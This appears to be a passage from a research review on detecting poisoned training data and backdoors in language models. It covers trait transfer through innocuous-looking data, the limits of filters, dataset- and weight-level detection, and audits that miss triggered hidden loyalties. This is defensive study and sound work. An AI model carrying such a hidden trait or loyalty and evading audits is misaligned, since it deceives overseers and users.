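Removing whole examples worked only in some cases. When a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to prefer dogs, the top-ranked 30% of the examples had as much effect as the full dataset. The ranking was much less useful for elephants in the same model. In a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, it was nearly useless for every animal except dogs.

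Ranking individual tokens was more reliable than ranking whole examples. In the dog experiment with the Qwen model, the top 10% of tokens transmitted the preference as effectively as the full set. Weckbecker and colleagues suggest that the signal sits in a few tokens scattered over many examples, so scoring a whole example averages much of it away. Averaging also hides a strange word when perplexity is computed over a whole text. But the tokens that carry the preference don't look strange, and using the method requires knowing which trait to look for.

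### Why every detector needs an assumption

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that no detector can find backdoors in general. If most of the hats in a set of photographs are on cats, a model may learn to treat a hat as a sign of a cat. The photographs are realistic and correctly labeled. Whether this is a backdoor depends on whether someone arranged it, which can't be determined from the data.

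Some of these shortcuts arise by accident. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a model trained on ImageNet classify the picture as a tennis ball, and adding antlers makes CIFAR-10 models more likely to see a deer. The argument rests on such examples rather than on a formal proof of impossibility, but they are enough to show that a detector must assume something about the clean data or the attack. Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by what they assume:

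| Assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples have separate embeddings | An adaptive attack keeps them together |
| The trigger has a certain form, such as being small | The trigger has another form |
| Poison makes the model worse on clean examples | Clean-label poison can be compatible with the normal task |
| Common features are enough to do the task well | Many useful features occur in only a few examples |

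They propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with a certain feature when k of its training examples have that feature. The feature's strength is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

If g(20) is 0.30 and g(21) is 0.34, the strength at 20 examples is 0.04. The assumption that the backdoor is the strongest feature is appealing because it is tied to the attack's success. If some other feature were stronger, it would make a better backdoor than the attacker's, and a defender would have no reason to remove the weaker one first. The resulting detector worked on a range of standard image backdoors, but it seems poorly suited to Phantom Transfer, where one more poisoned example probably changes the model very little.

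Perplexity, embedding and entropy filters each depend on an assumption about the poison, and a better threshold doesn't help when that assumption is false. Perplexity filters work only if poisoned examples are unusually surprising or predictable. Embedding filters work only if poisoned examples lie far from clean ones or close to one another. Entropy filters work only if the poison has a dominant trigger, and plain Phantom Transfer has no trigger.

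### Filtering and robust training

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, proved that, under certain conditions, training a model that resists poison is no easier than detecting the poison. They compare two tasks. In backdoor filtering, the defender removes enough poison that training on the remaining data gives a classifier that no permitted trigger can fool. In robust generalisation, the defender produces such a classifier from the poisoned data by any method. An algorithm for either task can be turned into an algorithm for the other.

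The conditions are strict:

- There are two classes, and some classifier of the type being trained labels every clean example correctly.
- The poisoned examples are mislabelled.
- The defender knows the full set of possible triggers, and none of them changes an example's true class.
- The classifiers are simple enough, in a technical sense (finite VC dimension), for results on a large sample to carry over to new data.
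- At most a third of the data is poisoned for the step from filtering to robust training, and at most a sixth for the reverse.

The equivalence also concerns how much data the tasks need, but it extends to computing time only if the defender can efficiently train a classifier to resist every permitted trigger.

The same paper links backdoors to spare capacity, meaning a model's ability to memorise arbitrary labels for unusual inputs while still getting ordinary ones right. A backdoor is possible if and only if the model has spare capacity of the relevant kind, and the number of poisoned examples that suffices doesn't grow with the amount of clean data. Souly and colleagues later found that the number needed to backdoor language models also stays roughly constant as clean data increases.

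Manoj and Blum also show that a defender can sometimes detect poison without locating it. If a dataset contains enough mislabelled examples with triggers, no classifier can both fit the dataset and resist the triggers, so training a classifier to resist them leaves a high error. In their test on handwritten digits, this error rose with the poison rate.

The theorems neither guarantee nor rule out a filter for data like Phantom Transfer's. The answers in that dataset are not mislabelled, and free-form text has no list of possible triggers.

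### Comparing whole datasets

A defender can examine the average of a dataset for a signal that is not visible in individual examples. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026) does this with sentence embeddings. For each prompt in a suspect dataset, the researchers obtained an answer from a clean model and subtracted the clean answer's embedding from the suspect answer's. They averaged these differences over the dataset and looked for the 20 terms closest to the result in a list of 780 topics.

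When the clean answers came from an unbiased copy of the model that had written the suspect data, a term related to the hidden bias appeared among the 20 terms for 97% of the datasets. Terms related to one of the other biases appeared 7% of the time. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect identification and 0 for chance, was 0.83. When the clean answers came from other models, the two rates were 57% and 11%, and the coefficient fell to 0.46. That last figure somewhat overstates the method's performance, because it comes from the best of eight variants, three of which scored zero or below.

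This is far better than any filter managed on single examples, but the method only suggests what a dataset may be biased about, not which examples to remove. Its suggestions are often rough, since it confused Reagan with Stalin and New York with the UK, and it can't tell praise from criticism. It also returns 20 terms for a clean dataset, so someone has to decide whether they mean anything.

These datasets, too, were entirely poisoned. If only 10% of the examples were poisoned, the average difference would be a tenth as large, and the defender would need about 100 times as many examples to measure it as precisely. *From Data to Behavior*, another 2026 study, found a related signal inside models that had not yet trained on the data. As the models processed 200 samples of innocent-looking text biased towards New York City, their hidden states became increasingly biased towards the city, compared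 with their hidden states on normal text.

Egan and colleagues compare trained models instead. They fine-tune the same base model separately on several datasets from one suspect source and record how its weights change each time. The skills that the model learns differ between datasets, while a hidden trait should change the weights in much the same way every time. Their estimate of the trait's direction is

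u = S⁻¹ Δ

where Δ is the average weight change and S measures how much the changes vary between datasets. In the simplest case, this divides the average along each direction by its variance. A skill with an average of 10 and a variance of 25 gets 0.4, while a trait with an average of only 1 but a variance of 0.01 gets 100.

Removing this direction from a newly fine-tuned model suppressed its animal preference with almost no loss in task performance. Amplifying it made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, so this step can reveal a trait nobody was looking for. However, Egan and colleagues tested only animal preferences without triggers, in one model fine-tuned with LoRA. The method also always returns a direction, even if the source has no hidden trait.

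### Provenance and audits of the trained model

Draganov and colleagues recommend combining such dataset-level checks with audits and provenance records, which show where data came from and, for synthetic data, which model wrote it. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* also suggests tracking the source and testing the model that generated the data. Neither paper measures how much this helps. The closest evidence is Jürß and Liò's result, where knowing which model wrote the data raised the coefficient from 0.46 to 0.83.

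Audits look for the trait after training. Draganov and colleagues asked models questions such as "Who or what is your loyalty towards?" and had GPT-5 judge whether something was off. They did this for models with a plain pro-Reagan bias and for models that favoured Catholicism only when Reagan came up. The table gives the share of evaluations in which the judge raised an alarm:

| Model | Plain bias | Triggered bias |
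|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 100% | 10% |
| Gemma-3 | 100% | 80% |
| OLMo-2 | 100% | 0% |
| Control: unpoisoned Gemma-3 | 30% | 10% |

Direct questioning flagged the plain bias every time, but it also flagged 30% of the control evaluations. When the bias had a trigger, only Gemma-3's result clearly differed from the control. The percentages are all multiples of 10, which suggests about ten evaluations per model, so the smaller differences may be noise. The control is also a poor match for the other three models.

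Evaluations that raised an alarm usually didn't identify the problem. For the plain bias, the judge recognised that someone had steered the model's opinions in 0% to 60% of evaluations, depending on the model. For the triggered bias, it never identified a backdoor or mentioned Reagan or Catholicism, even for Gemma-3. The standard form of Petri, an automated tool that questions a model over several turns, gave poisoned models a "needs attention" score of 6.2 to 7.8 out of 10, compared with 6.4 for the control.

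*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that a fixed set of audit questions never exposed a model's hidden loyalty to a politician unless the auditor already knew which politician to ask about.
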